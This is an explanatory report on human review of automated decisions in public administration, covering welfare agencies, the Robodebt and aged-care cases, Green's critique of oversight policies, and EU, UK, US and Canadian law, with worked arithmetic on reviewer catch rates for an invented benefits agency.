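# Human review of high-risk automated actions in public administration: design, reviewer workload and backlogs

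## What a human review step is

In public administration, a human review step is a safeguard in which an official examines a decision that software has made or nearly made, and can change or stop it. The decision might concern a benefit claim, a visa application or a tax bill. Public agencies often cite this review when they defend automation in matters that affect people's income or legal status. The protection it gives depends on when the official examines the case and what the official is allowed to do about an error.

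### Automated decisions in public bodies today

Services Australia, the Australian agency that handles federal welfare, child support and health payments, had more than 600 automated processes in use on 30 October 2024, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025). It processed 468.5 million claims in 2023-24. That total includes health claims, so it is not a count of benefit decisions.

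About 95% of the agency's automations follow fixed rules instead of making predictions from data. Some process a claim from start to finish, after business rules have checked that the claim suits an automated outcome. In others, service officers do the tasks that need manual assessment before the claim proceeds to an automated outcome. Other programs log into the agency's applications and collect and enter data as a clerk would.

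In its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, Services Australia also commits not to use AI to process claims, and to leave final decisions to a human where AI assists. But most of the agency's automation is simpler than AI, so the commitment doesn't cover it. Fixed rules can still process a claim from start to finish with no human decision.

In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published research on the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them.

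### Automated action, high risk and review

An automated action is a decision or other step that software takes in an agency's name, or prepares for an official to accept almost automatically. The software need not use AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also covers systems that run on predefined rules. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that compared tax records with the income benefit recipients had reported. Discrepancies often led to debt notices.

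The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a narrower term. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reserves the word "decision" for outcomes that involve some evaluation of personal information. A program that only applies a simple rule set beforehand by a human makes no decision of its own. The wider term is more useful for a benefits office, because a wrong date in a database can stop a payment just as a bad prediction can. The ICO's guidance is also still provisional. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), and in November the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

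An automated action is high-risk if it can cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm to a person's income, status, liberty or rights. The ICO lists refusals of housing support or a visa, tax liabilities and fines among decisions with legal effect, and a mistake in any of these can do such harm. But legal effect alone is a poor guide to risk, because a small yearly increase in a benefit also has legal effect and rarely hurts anyone. The harm also depends on a person's circumstances. A payment that arrives a week late may cause some households to miss their rent but only inconvenience others. The ICO advises organisations that cannot confidently tell whom a decision will seriously affect to apply the safeguards to everyone.

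A review step is a point designed into a process at which a named official examines an automated action and can change or stop it. A clerk who happens to notice an odd figure is helpful, but this is not a review step because the agency did not plan for it. A person who supplies the data is not a reviewer either, because there is no result yet to examine. The ICO similarly treats a decision as automated when a human only enters the data and the system then decides. The Australian service officers who complete a manual task within a claim do contribute judgement, but the claim has no review step unless someone also examines the outcome that follows.

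Review is easily confused with three other activities. The first is monitoring, in which staff watch the whole system through totals, error logs and complaints. The most they can do is switch the system off. Services Australia, for instance, has committed to immediately pausing any system that stops meeting the agency's requirements. Monitoring may show that refusals doubled overnight, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether a particular refusal was right.

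An audit also covers more than a single case, including the reviewers themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends regular external audits of how much officials rely on the software's output, whether they have enough time and information to intervene, and whether their training encourages them to challenge that output.

A human review step is part of the agency's own process. In an appeal, the affected person exercises a legal right to have a body outside the original chain of decision, such as a tribunal, rule on their case.

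### Where review can sit

An agency can review actions before or after they take effect, at the affected person's request, or in a sample of cases. It can also combine these.

Only review before an automated action takes effect can keep a wrong action from affecting the person at all. For example, when software recommends stopping a benefit, the case waits until an official reads the file and either approves or cancels the stop. The EDPS regards this period as the one in which oversight can matter most. The ICO says human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the result can still change. Review prevents only the errors that officials recognise in the cases they see. It also takes time, so a queue that protects some people from wrong refusals can delay correct payments to others, who go without money while their files wait.

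In review after effect, an official routinely examines actions already in force. It suits payments that cannot wait. The official can shorten a harm by restoring a benefit and paying the arrears, but cannot give back the weeks without income or a tenancy the person lost in them. The danger is clearest where an agency cancels payments automatically, because any correction comes after the payments have stopped. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, reported on automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA*. He found that the cancellations were not lawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*.

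Review can also start at the affected person's request. The agency tells the person what it decided and how to challenge it. If the person asks for human review, an official examines the original data and anything new the person provides, and may change the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this "human intervention", to distinguish it from "human involvement" before the decision. The agency must act within one month, or up to two months more if the request is complex or the person has made several. The ICO observes that people often ask for review and contest the decision at the same time, so review can be hard to distinguish from an appeal in practice. The request leads to a review step as long as an official of the agency re-examines the case and can change the result.

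Review at this position has a great advantage, because the affected person knows things no file contains, but it finds only the errors somebody contests. People may not know that software decided their case, as the EDPS points out, and Australian agencies disclose this so poorly that the people affected have little chance of finding out. Review at this position will also miss most errors in a person's favour, because few people have reason to contest an overpayment, even though the agency may later demand the money back.

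Sampling is for agencies that make more decisions than their officials can read. Officials review a selection, estimate how often the software makes mistakes, and check whether it treats some groups of people worse than others. The EDPS describes sampling as retrospective by nature: the harm may have happened before anyone sees the case, and people outside the sample get no correction. An agency could review its sample before the actions take effect, but that would protect only the people in the sample. Sampling can prevent an error from recurring, provided that someone uses the findings to fix the system. The EDPS therefore asks for findings to be linked to system updates, and for heavier sampling where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low.

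The ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks as human involvement, because some decisions will go unchecked. Spot checks also do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person does not initiate them.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose that software writes a letter refusing a claim and an official signs it. The letter is an automated action, because the software prepared it for near-automatic acceptance. Whether there is a review step depends on what the official does before signing. Two employment examples from the ICO mark the difference. An HR manager who goes through clocking-in data and then decides to warn an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved, according to the ICO. A hiring manager who rejects a candidate with a click, on the strength of a low automated score, is not, in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. By the same reasoning, an official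 who compares the letter with the claimant's file, and has the authority to send a different letter, is a reviewer. One who signs a stack of letters between two meetings is not, whatever the procedure manual calls the signature. (Even an official who does read the file may lean towards the software's answer, a tendency known as automation bias.)

An official who may return a case but not change the result is harder to classify. A current example is the use of Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes the tool as a national digital system for decisions about older people's needs and their eligibility for subsidised care at home. The government made it mandatory in November 2025. An assessor collects information about the person, and two algorithms then determine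 matters such as funding level and priority for a place. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), assessors help to prepare the care plan and approve some services, but they cannot replace a result on eligibility, funding or priority, even if they consider it clinically inappropriate. Under a procedure announced in July, they can refer wrong results to the health department, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian.

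Because the definition uses the word "stop", returning a case counts as a review step only if it suspends the result until someone with authority has looked at the case again, and even then it is a weak one. If the result stays in force meanwhile, the assessor has only reported an error, and the reviewer is whichever departmental official can correct it.

In October 2026 the Ombudsman recommended changing the law to let assessors themselves override mistaken results, as Orange City Life reported in *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The government declined to adopt a broad override, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Meanwhile,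 older people and their families have had to request reviews themselves. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since the tool's introduction, iTnews reported. Neither that number nor the Ombudsman's investigation shows how often the tool is wrong, and Social Mag notes that he did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy.

If a fraud flag only refers a case to a human investigator, she makes the first decision about the benefit herself, from the evidence she gathers, rather than reviewing an existing one. The flag is still an automated action, because choosing whom to investigate is a step taken in the agency's name, and it can do harm. The EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search, where officers release a suspect after human assessment but the arrest has already happened. To review the flag itself,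 an official would need to check it before anyone approaches the claimant.

If the flag also suspends the payment, the suspension is itself a high-risk automated action. The ICO treats an automated freeze on a bank account over possible fraud as a decision that can be significant, and a suspended benefit can leave a person just as short of money. The investigation can serve as the human review after the suspension takes effect, if the investigator has the power to lift it.

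### Who the reviewers are

Reviewers are usually caseworkers, assessors or team leaders, who must fit review around interviews, phone calls and the claims that software cannot handle. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. The client advisers who dealt with those job seekers had the authority to override the algorithm, but the EDPS lists excessive workloads among the obstacles that kept them from doing so effectively. In Robodebt, too, ordinary employees were formally responsible for checking debt notices while working under targets for the volume of notices.

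### An invented benefits agency

The figures below describe an invented benefits agency that uses software to decide most claims and changes of circumstances. It sends some of these decisions to caseworkers, who review them alongside their other duties. A real agency would know most of these figures from its own records, but it could only estimate the share of wrong decisions, which is assumed here.

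| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Automated benefit decisions | 4,000 a week |
| Share of these decisions that are wrong | 5% |
| Decisions referred to a person | 800 a week |
| Time for one review | 12 minutes |
| Caseworkers who carry out reviews | 30 |
| Time each caseworker can give to review | 6 hours a week |

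## The argument that review makes automated action safer

The argument for human review looks simple. Software makes mistakes, an official checks its work, and so fewer mistakes reach the public. But review prevents the harm from a particular wrong action only if six things are true:

1. The wrong action reaches a reviewer.
2. The reviewer has information that reveals the error.
3. The reviewer examines that information.
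4. The reviewer judges the case better than the software did.
5. The reviewer has the power to change the result.
6. The change comes before the harm.

If any one of these six premises is false, the wrong action still causes harm, even if the agency has arranged the other five well. The EDPS rejects twelve common assumptions about how people supervise automated decisions, most of which match one of these premises.

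### The six premises

An agency that cannot review every case has to choose which ones an official sees, and it often leaves that choice to software. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to an official. A system can have very low confidence in its result and still decide the case, because nobody built in a way to refer it. The EDPS suggests that welfare software should alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. Such alerts catch only errors that make the data conflict. If two databases hold the same wrong date, the software detects no conflict and the decision takes effect without review.

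The reviewer then needs evidence about the case, which is different from an explanation of the software's reasoning. If an employer reports one month's wages twice, the software may stop a payment because the claimant's income appears to be over the limit. The screen may state that reason correctly, but the reviewer can't see the error unless she can also open the payslip. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on algorithms in US public benefits, therefore advise agencies to give staff the data the claimant submitted as well as the system's reading of it. Explanations can also do harm. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

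Even reviewers who are able to spot an error have to look for it. In Robodebt, targets for the volume of debt notices discouraged staff from looking. Reviewers can also become less attentive because the software is usually helpful. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, in which people who received direct answers from a system relied on it more over time and then missed even obvious errors when it began to give wrong guidance. He does not give the size of the effect in the article.

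*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) raises a puzzle about the premise on judgement, taken from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Organisations install automatic systems because these outperform their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the systems. Part of the answer is that reviewers only need to be better than the software on the cases they see. In the invented agency, the software is right in 95% of its 4,000 weekly decisions, but the 800 that go to caseworkers contain 140 of the 200 errors, so it is right in only 82.5% of those. A caseworker who decides 90% of cases correctly is less accurate than the software overall but more accurate on these 800. If the 800 were picked at random, they would contain about 40 errors, and a caseworker who always replaced the software's answer with her own would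 raise that to about 80.

The formal power to override a system may have little effect in practice. According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland's public employment service discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Reviewers may also worry about the consequences for themselves if they override the software and it later proves right. Those who do feel free to decide may do so in their employer's interest. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow the recommendations of a fair system than those of an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

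Finally, reviewers must correct an error before it causes harm, and a long wait for review can itself cause harm. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming a decision in the claimant's favour during periods when they cannot review cases promptly.

### How the premises combine

The catch rate is the share of wrong actions put before reviewers that they correct. To correct a wrong action, a reviewer needs information, attention, judgement and power. If each of these is present in 88% of the wrong cases where the earlier ones are present, the catch rate is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or about 60%. About 40% of the wrong actions then go uncorrected, even though each part of the process looks sound on its own.

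If judgement alone fails, and reviewers who have read the file recognise only 22% of the errors in it, the catch rate falls to 15%. Even if better screens, more time and encouragement to override all worked perfectly, the catch rate would rise only to 22%. A general programme to "strengthen oversight" can therefore achieve very little, so the agency has to find the weakest premise first.

### Independent errors

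A second check adds most when its errors are independent of the first check's, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the software is wrong. Suppose a caseworker would get 10% of the agency's decisions wrong if she made them herself. If her mistakes are independent of the software's, she misses 10% of its errors and catches the other 90%. But if her mistakes include every case the software gets wrong, she corrects none of its errors, even though she would still be right about 90% of all decisions.

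In a benefits office, the caseworker's mistakes overlap with the software's for several reasons. She may read the same faulty database. She usually sees the software's answer before forming her own, which makes automation bias more likely. She may also share a prejudice with the people whose past decisions shaped the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which people followed algorithmic advice more strongly when it matched stereotypes.

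An agency can reduce the overlap by sending the reviewer to a different source, such as the employer or the claimant. It can also have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the software's. According to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, wrong outputs sway staff less when staff make their own judgement first. The EDPS describes a stricter arrangement in which two reviewers assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's answer. All of these take longer than reading a recommendation and agreeing with it, so the agency loses some of the speed it bought the software for.

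### How many errors remain

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, and some of these turn a right action into a wrong one. The number of errors left after review is therefore:

wrong actions left = all wrong actions − (wrong actions referred × catch rate) + (right actions referred × false correction rate)

The invented agency refers 140 wrong decisions and 660 right ones each week. The table compares two catch rates, with a false correction rate of 3% in both cases.

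| Per week | 60% catch rate | 15% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 84 | 21 |
| Errors that reviewers introduce | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 136 | 199 |
| Share of all 4,000 decisions | 3.4% | 5.0% |

At a 60% catch rate, review cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.4%, a real gain but far smaller than "a human checks the high-risk cases" suggests. Even perfect reviewers would leave 1.5% of decisions wrong, because 60 errors never reach a caseworker. At a 15% catch rate, review reduces errors by only about one a week. The reviews take 160 hours of caseworkers' time in either case, which is two and a half hours per error removed at the higher catch rate and about 160 hours at the lower one.

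The same formula gives the break-even point. The referred cases include 660 right decisions and 140 wrong ones, so review removes more errors than it adds only if the catch rate is more than about 4.7 times the false correction rate. If the false correction rate is 3%, the catch rate must be above about 14%. Reviewers who approve nearly everything unread correct few errors and introduce few, so the error rate stays near 5%.

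An agency can read its reviewers' override rate from its records, but the rate does not show whether review makes decisions more accurate. With the higher catch rate, caseworkers change 104 of the 800 decisions, or 13%. They would also change 104 if they corrected only 21 errors and changed 83 correct decisions to wrong ones, which would leave 262 wrong decisions a week instead of 200. A low override rate is equally ambiguous. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Officers might reach that figure by never thinking for themselves, or by carefully checking a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

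The formula leaves out the severity of errors and the delay caused by review, which both matter to claimants. It counts a wrongly refused disability benefit and a small overpayment as one error each, although the refusal is usually much worse. Every week 660 correct decisions wait for a caseworker, and the people waiting for money gain nothing from the review.

### Green's two objections

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, often on the model of the EU's data protection law. Fourteen, including all ten on risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare, stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

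Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Most of the research he reviews finds that people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong, following bad advice and rejecting good advice. Police in London, for instance, believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges make the opposite mistake. They often override risk scores, frequently to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release. Green does mention a contrary case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a child-welfare screening tool's errors.

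Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and reviewers cannot look up the outcome. But a caseworker who suspects that the software counted a month's wages twice can check a payslip. Green's evidence is therefore a weaker guide to reviewing factual mistakes in benefits than to reviewing fraud-risk scores, for example. It is still somewhat relevant to factual mistakes, because studies of automation bias include people who followed a wrong recommendation with contradicting evidence in front of them. A caseworker may likewise fail to check an available payslip.

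The other objection is that a review requirement makes faulty systems acceptable. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged the program's flaws but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it changes sentences, so the court should have examined whether the score was good enough to change them.

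The invented agency illustrates this objection. Suppose its managers had accepted worse software, with an error rate of 8%, because caseworkers would review the risky cases. If the same 70% of errors reached the caseworkers, and they caught 60% of those but wrongly changed 3% of the correct decisions they reviewed, about 203 wrong decisions would remain each week, slightly more than the 200 that the better software makes with no review. Reviewers may correct more errors than they introduce and still leave the public worse off, if the agency bought the worse software because they would be reviewing it.

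Some systems violate people's rights even when their outputs are accurate, so a reviewer who corrects the inaccurate ones leaves the main problem in place. Green thinks better oversight could make things worse in these cases, because critics would find it harder to argue against using the system at all.

### The moral crumple zone

A review step also changes who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can bear responsibility for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, because the human operator similarly takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

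One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. When cooling water stopped circulating, the plant shut down automatically and backup pumps started, as designed. But a valve stuck open and let water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. In the terms used here, they made a false correction because they lacked the right information, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that began the accident but had chosen to keep the reactor running. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

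In a more recent case that Green describes, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers' investigation. But the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

A benefits caseworker can easily end up in the same position. If she has twelve minutes to review a case and approves a wrongful stop to someone's benefits, the file carries her name but not the names of the managers who chose the software and set the time limit. The EDPS recommends that agencies ask why the system and its procedures allowed such a failure, not only why the operator missed it.

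### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the main check from the individual case to the decision to adopt the system. He does not want agencies to let algorithms run without people, nor does he want to ban algorithms from government. Institutional oversight would apply to uses above some threshold of risk and would have two stages.

In the first stage, the agency has to justify the system in writing. It starts by identifying uses that no safeguard could make acceptable, and Green would include police facial recognition among them. For other uses, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and how strongly rigorous tests support the algorithm. The answers to both questions suggest who should make the decision.

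| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If the plan combines people and software, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then experiments with the officials who will use the system. The agency should adopt the system only if these tests indicate that officials can oversee it and that their decisions improve. It should keep monitoring their oversight and decisions afterwards.

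In the second stage the public, or a body that answers to it, approves or rejects the plan. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must consider the comments it receives.

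The proposal answers the legitimacy objection well, because the agency has to defend the software before it can cite human review as a safeguard. The EDPS has also recommended public evaluation and approval before deployment as a complement to human oversight. But the procedure would be slow, and an agency with hundreds of automated processes would argue about which ones fall above the threshold. A laboratory test also cannot reproduce a caseworker's hundredth review on a busy day, so much depends on later monitoring. Green himself calls strong public participation in such decisions an open challenge.

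### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A defender of review can accept most of Green's evidence and still want an official in the process, because catching errors is only one reason to have one. Green himself sets out the argument for discretion, which is that public policies have vague and conflicting aims, and officials fit them to circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Suppose a benefits agency may waive a penalty if the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. An official has to judge whether a sick child and a cancelled bus amount to a good reason. If two sensible officials could disagree, there is no known right answer against which to measure a catch rate.

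People are also owed reasons for decisions about them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that in the United States, due process generally entitles someone who loses a benefit to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. An official who understands the decision can answer the claimant's questions about it, which is valuable even when the decision was right, and the claimant can then decide whether to contest it.

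Dignity is harder to measure, but many people care deeply about it. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Someone who is about to lose her income may reasonably want another person to consider her situation, even if the result is the same. She may also want someone to be accountable for the decision, since a tribunal or parliamentary committee can ask an official, but not a program, to justify it.

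These are good reasons, and a low catch rate does not refute them, but they depend on several of the same premises. An official who signs letters unread exercises no discretion and has no reasons to give. One who cannot change the result cannot give the claimant a real hearing, only a conversation, and is accountable only in the sense that Elish criticises. Hearings also fall short when the hearing officer defers to the algorithm, which Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say happens often.

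These purposes also call for a different kind of review. A caseworker who silently checks a file may catch an error, but the claimant learns nothing and has no chance to speak. Green argues that officials should make decisions that need real discretion themselves, with the algorithm in a supporting role at most. This is persuasive for discretion, but less so for reasons and a hearing, which people may want even about a simple calculation. An agency that keeps its reviewers for these purposes should say so, and should not claim that they reduce errors unless it has measured that.

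### Evidence an agency should produce

Green would assume that oversight does not work until the agency provides evidence that it does. The evidence should cover each premise, because good results on one are not evidence for the others.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions reach a reviewer | The error rate in a random sample of decisions that no one reviewed |
| The reviewer has the information | The known causes of error, compared with the records a reviewer can open |
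| The reviewer examines it | The time spent on each case and the records opened |
| The reviewer judges better than the software | The catch rate and false correction rate, from cases with a known right answer |
| The reviewer can change the result | The overrides made, and how often managers reversed or discouraged them |
| The change comes in time | The share of corrections made before the action took effect |

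Agencies need to keep testing human oversight after launch. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to the system, and whether the task leaves room for scrutiny under time pressure. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to record when and for whom staff change a result, to reveal unfair use of that power. They also advise senior staff to investigate if the override rate suddenly drops. Agencies have no agreed way to measure any of this, and the EDPS sees an urgent need for standard measures of how well oversight works.

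The literature gives agencies reason to be careful with claims that human review is effective. *Rethinking the Loop*, by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, says that human oversight improves outcomes and cites Green, although he concluded that it mostly does not. The same report later describes research in which people struggle to use algorithmic advice well, even after training. An agency should therefore rely on figures from its own reviewers and cases.

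Review should also be compared with other uses of the same money. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They advise that someone with the authority to change the system should fix it, because front-line staff would have to correct the assessments one at a time, for as long as the system runs, and would miss some.

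## What the law counts as real review

In the EU, an agency may break data protection law if it sends out automated benefit refusals that an official signed without reading. Statutes rarely define real review, but courts, regulators and governments have described most of its elements. The reviewer needs authority to change the result, competence to judge it, information about the case and enough time.

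### When the rules apply

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Benefits agencies mostly have to rely on legal permission. Article 22 guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent, and leaves the safeguards for legally permitted decisions to the law that permits them. A non-binding recital mentions human intervention for all three. Whether a claimant can insist on human intervention therefore depends largely on national law.

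If an official really takes part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. This gives organisations a reason to claim human involvement where there is little. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. In 2026 a European authority fined an online platform that had deactivated people's accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, with no human assessment, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. The platform could still appeal. The case appears to be Uber's, in which Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) puts the fine at €825 million.

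The Court of Justice of the EU made this escape harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of their score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to, since it would not count as having made a decision.

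The ruling concerned a private company, but its reasoning also fits a fraud score that one public body produces and another nearly always follows. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so high agreement between officials and software is a warning sign but not proof of strong reliance.

Software that only chooses whom to investigate is a harder case. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch agencies may select people by risk for officials to assess without a specific law, provided the agency has first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination. The government set out the limits of this advice in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Agencies may use the selection only to judge whether they need to act, for example by making enquiries, and an official must handle the case before the person faces any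 consequences.

The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, could not show that it kept within these limits. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter asking it for a plan to test its selection tools, reports that it had more than 100 in use. For more than half, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. Some tools had no human intervention, or nobody knew whether they had any. The authority added that the law does not always require human intervention, for example when the final decision has no significant effect. In its response, the Belastingdienst summarised the concern as intervention that was either missing or not yet demonstrable. An agency that keeps no evidence of its reviews is in a weak position even if its officials did them well.

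The invented agency has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its caseworkers see 800 of its 4,000 weekly decisions, so the other 3,200 are solely automated, and any of those with significant effects must fall under one of the exceptions. If the caseworkers approve the 800 without reading them, those 800 are solely automated too.

The UK no longer has this general prohibition for most decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. A decision counts as solely automated if there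 was no "meaningful" human involvement. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it makes the extent of profiling a relevant factor and lets ministers specify cases that do or do not qualify.

The duties in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, still apply when a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign suitable people to do so. Neither duty was yet in force at the end of 2026. An amending law, the Omnibus, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Act generally excludes software that only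 runs rules written by people, so much of the automation in a typical benefits office would fall outside it.

The United States and Canada have set rules for their own agencies. US memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to adopt the memorandum's minimum practices or stop using the AI, unless they obtained a waiver. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers rule-based software. It sorts systems into four levels by how serious and reversible their effects are, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

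| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with European guidelines | Reviewer can change the decision | Required | All relevant data | No minimum for a review; one month to answer a request |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Reviewer can disregard, override or reverse the output | Competence and training | The system's limits and how to read its output | Not specified |
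| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with draft guidance | Reviewer can alter the decision | Training | Relevant data | Review must come before the decision applies; no minimum |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "Suitable" human oversight and intervention | Training and assessment | Enough understanding to interpret the output | "Timely" human review for affected people |
| Canada's Directive | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Training increases with level | Documentation of the system | Not specified |

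### Authority

The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, according to the European guidelines on Article 22. Under the AI Act, the person overseeing the system must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and Article 26 requires the agency to give that person the necessary authority. In the UK, the ICO asks whether a human has the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision before it is applied.

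An official may formally have the power to correct an automated result but be unable to use it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. In Poland, employment advisers rarely made corrections in the system that sorted job seekers. They were told in the system's handbook that the software recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves.

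The Dutch authority would let reviewers make honest mistakes without punishment, while the organisation still checks the quality of their work. This is difficult for managers to balance, because a log of overrides may feel like surveillance even if it is meant to improve the software. Logging approvals in the same way would help, because if only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing is always easier.

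An organisation's instructions can also limit its reviewers' authority. In another Dutch example, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells both its reviewers and the designers of its algorithm not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A benefits agency with a savings target could easily do something similar. The software's interface may also limit reviewers, for instance if it offers only "approve" and "reject" to an official who could once arrange something in between.

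Canada's Directive requires a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels, but someone can formally make that decision without much freedom to depart from the software's recommendation. The American memorandum is looser. It requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable" for the use, and largely leaves each agency to work out what powers that implies.

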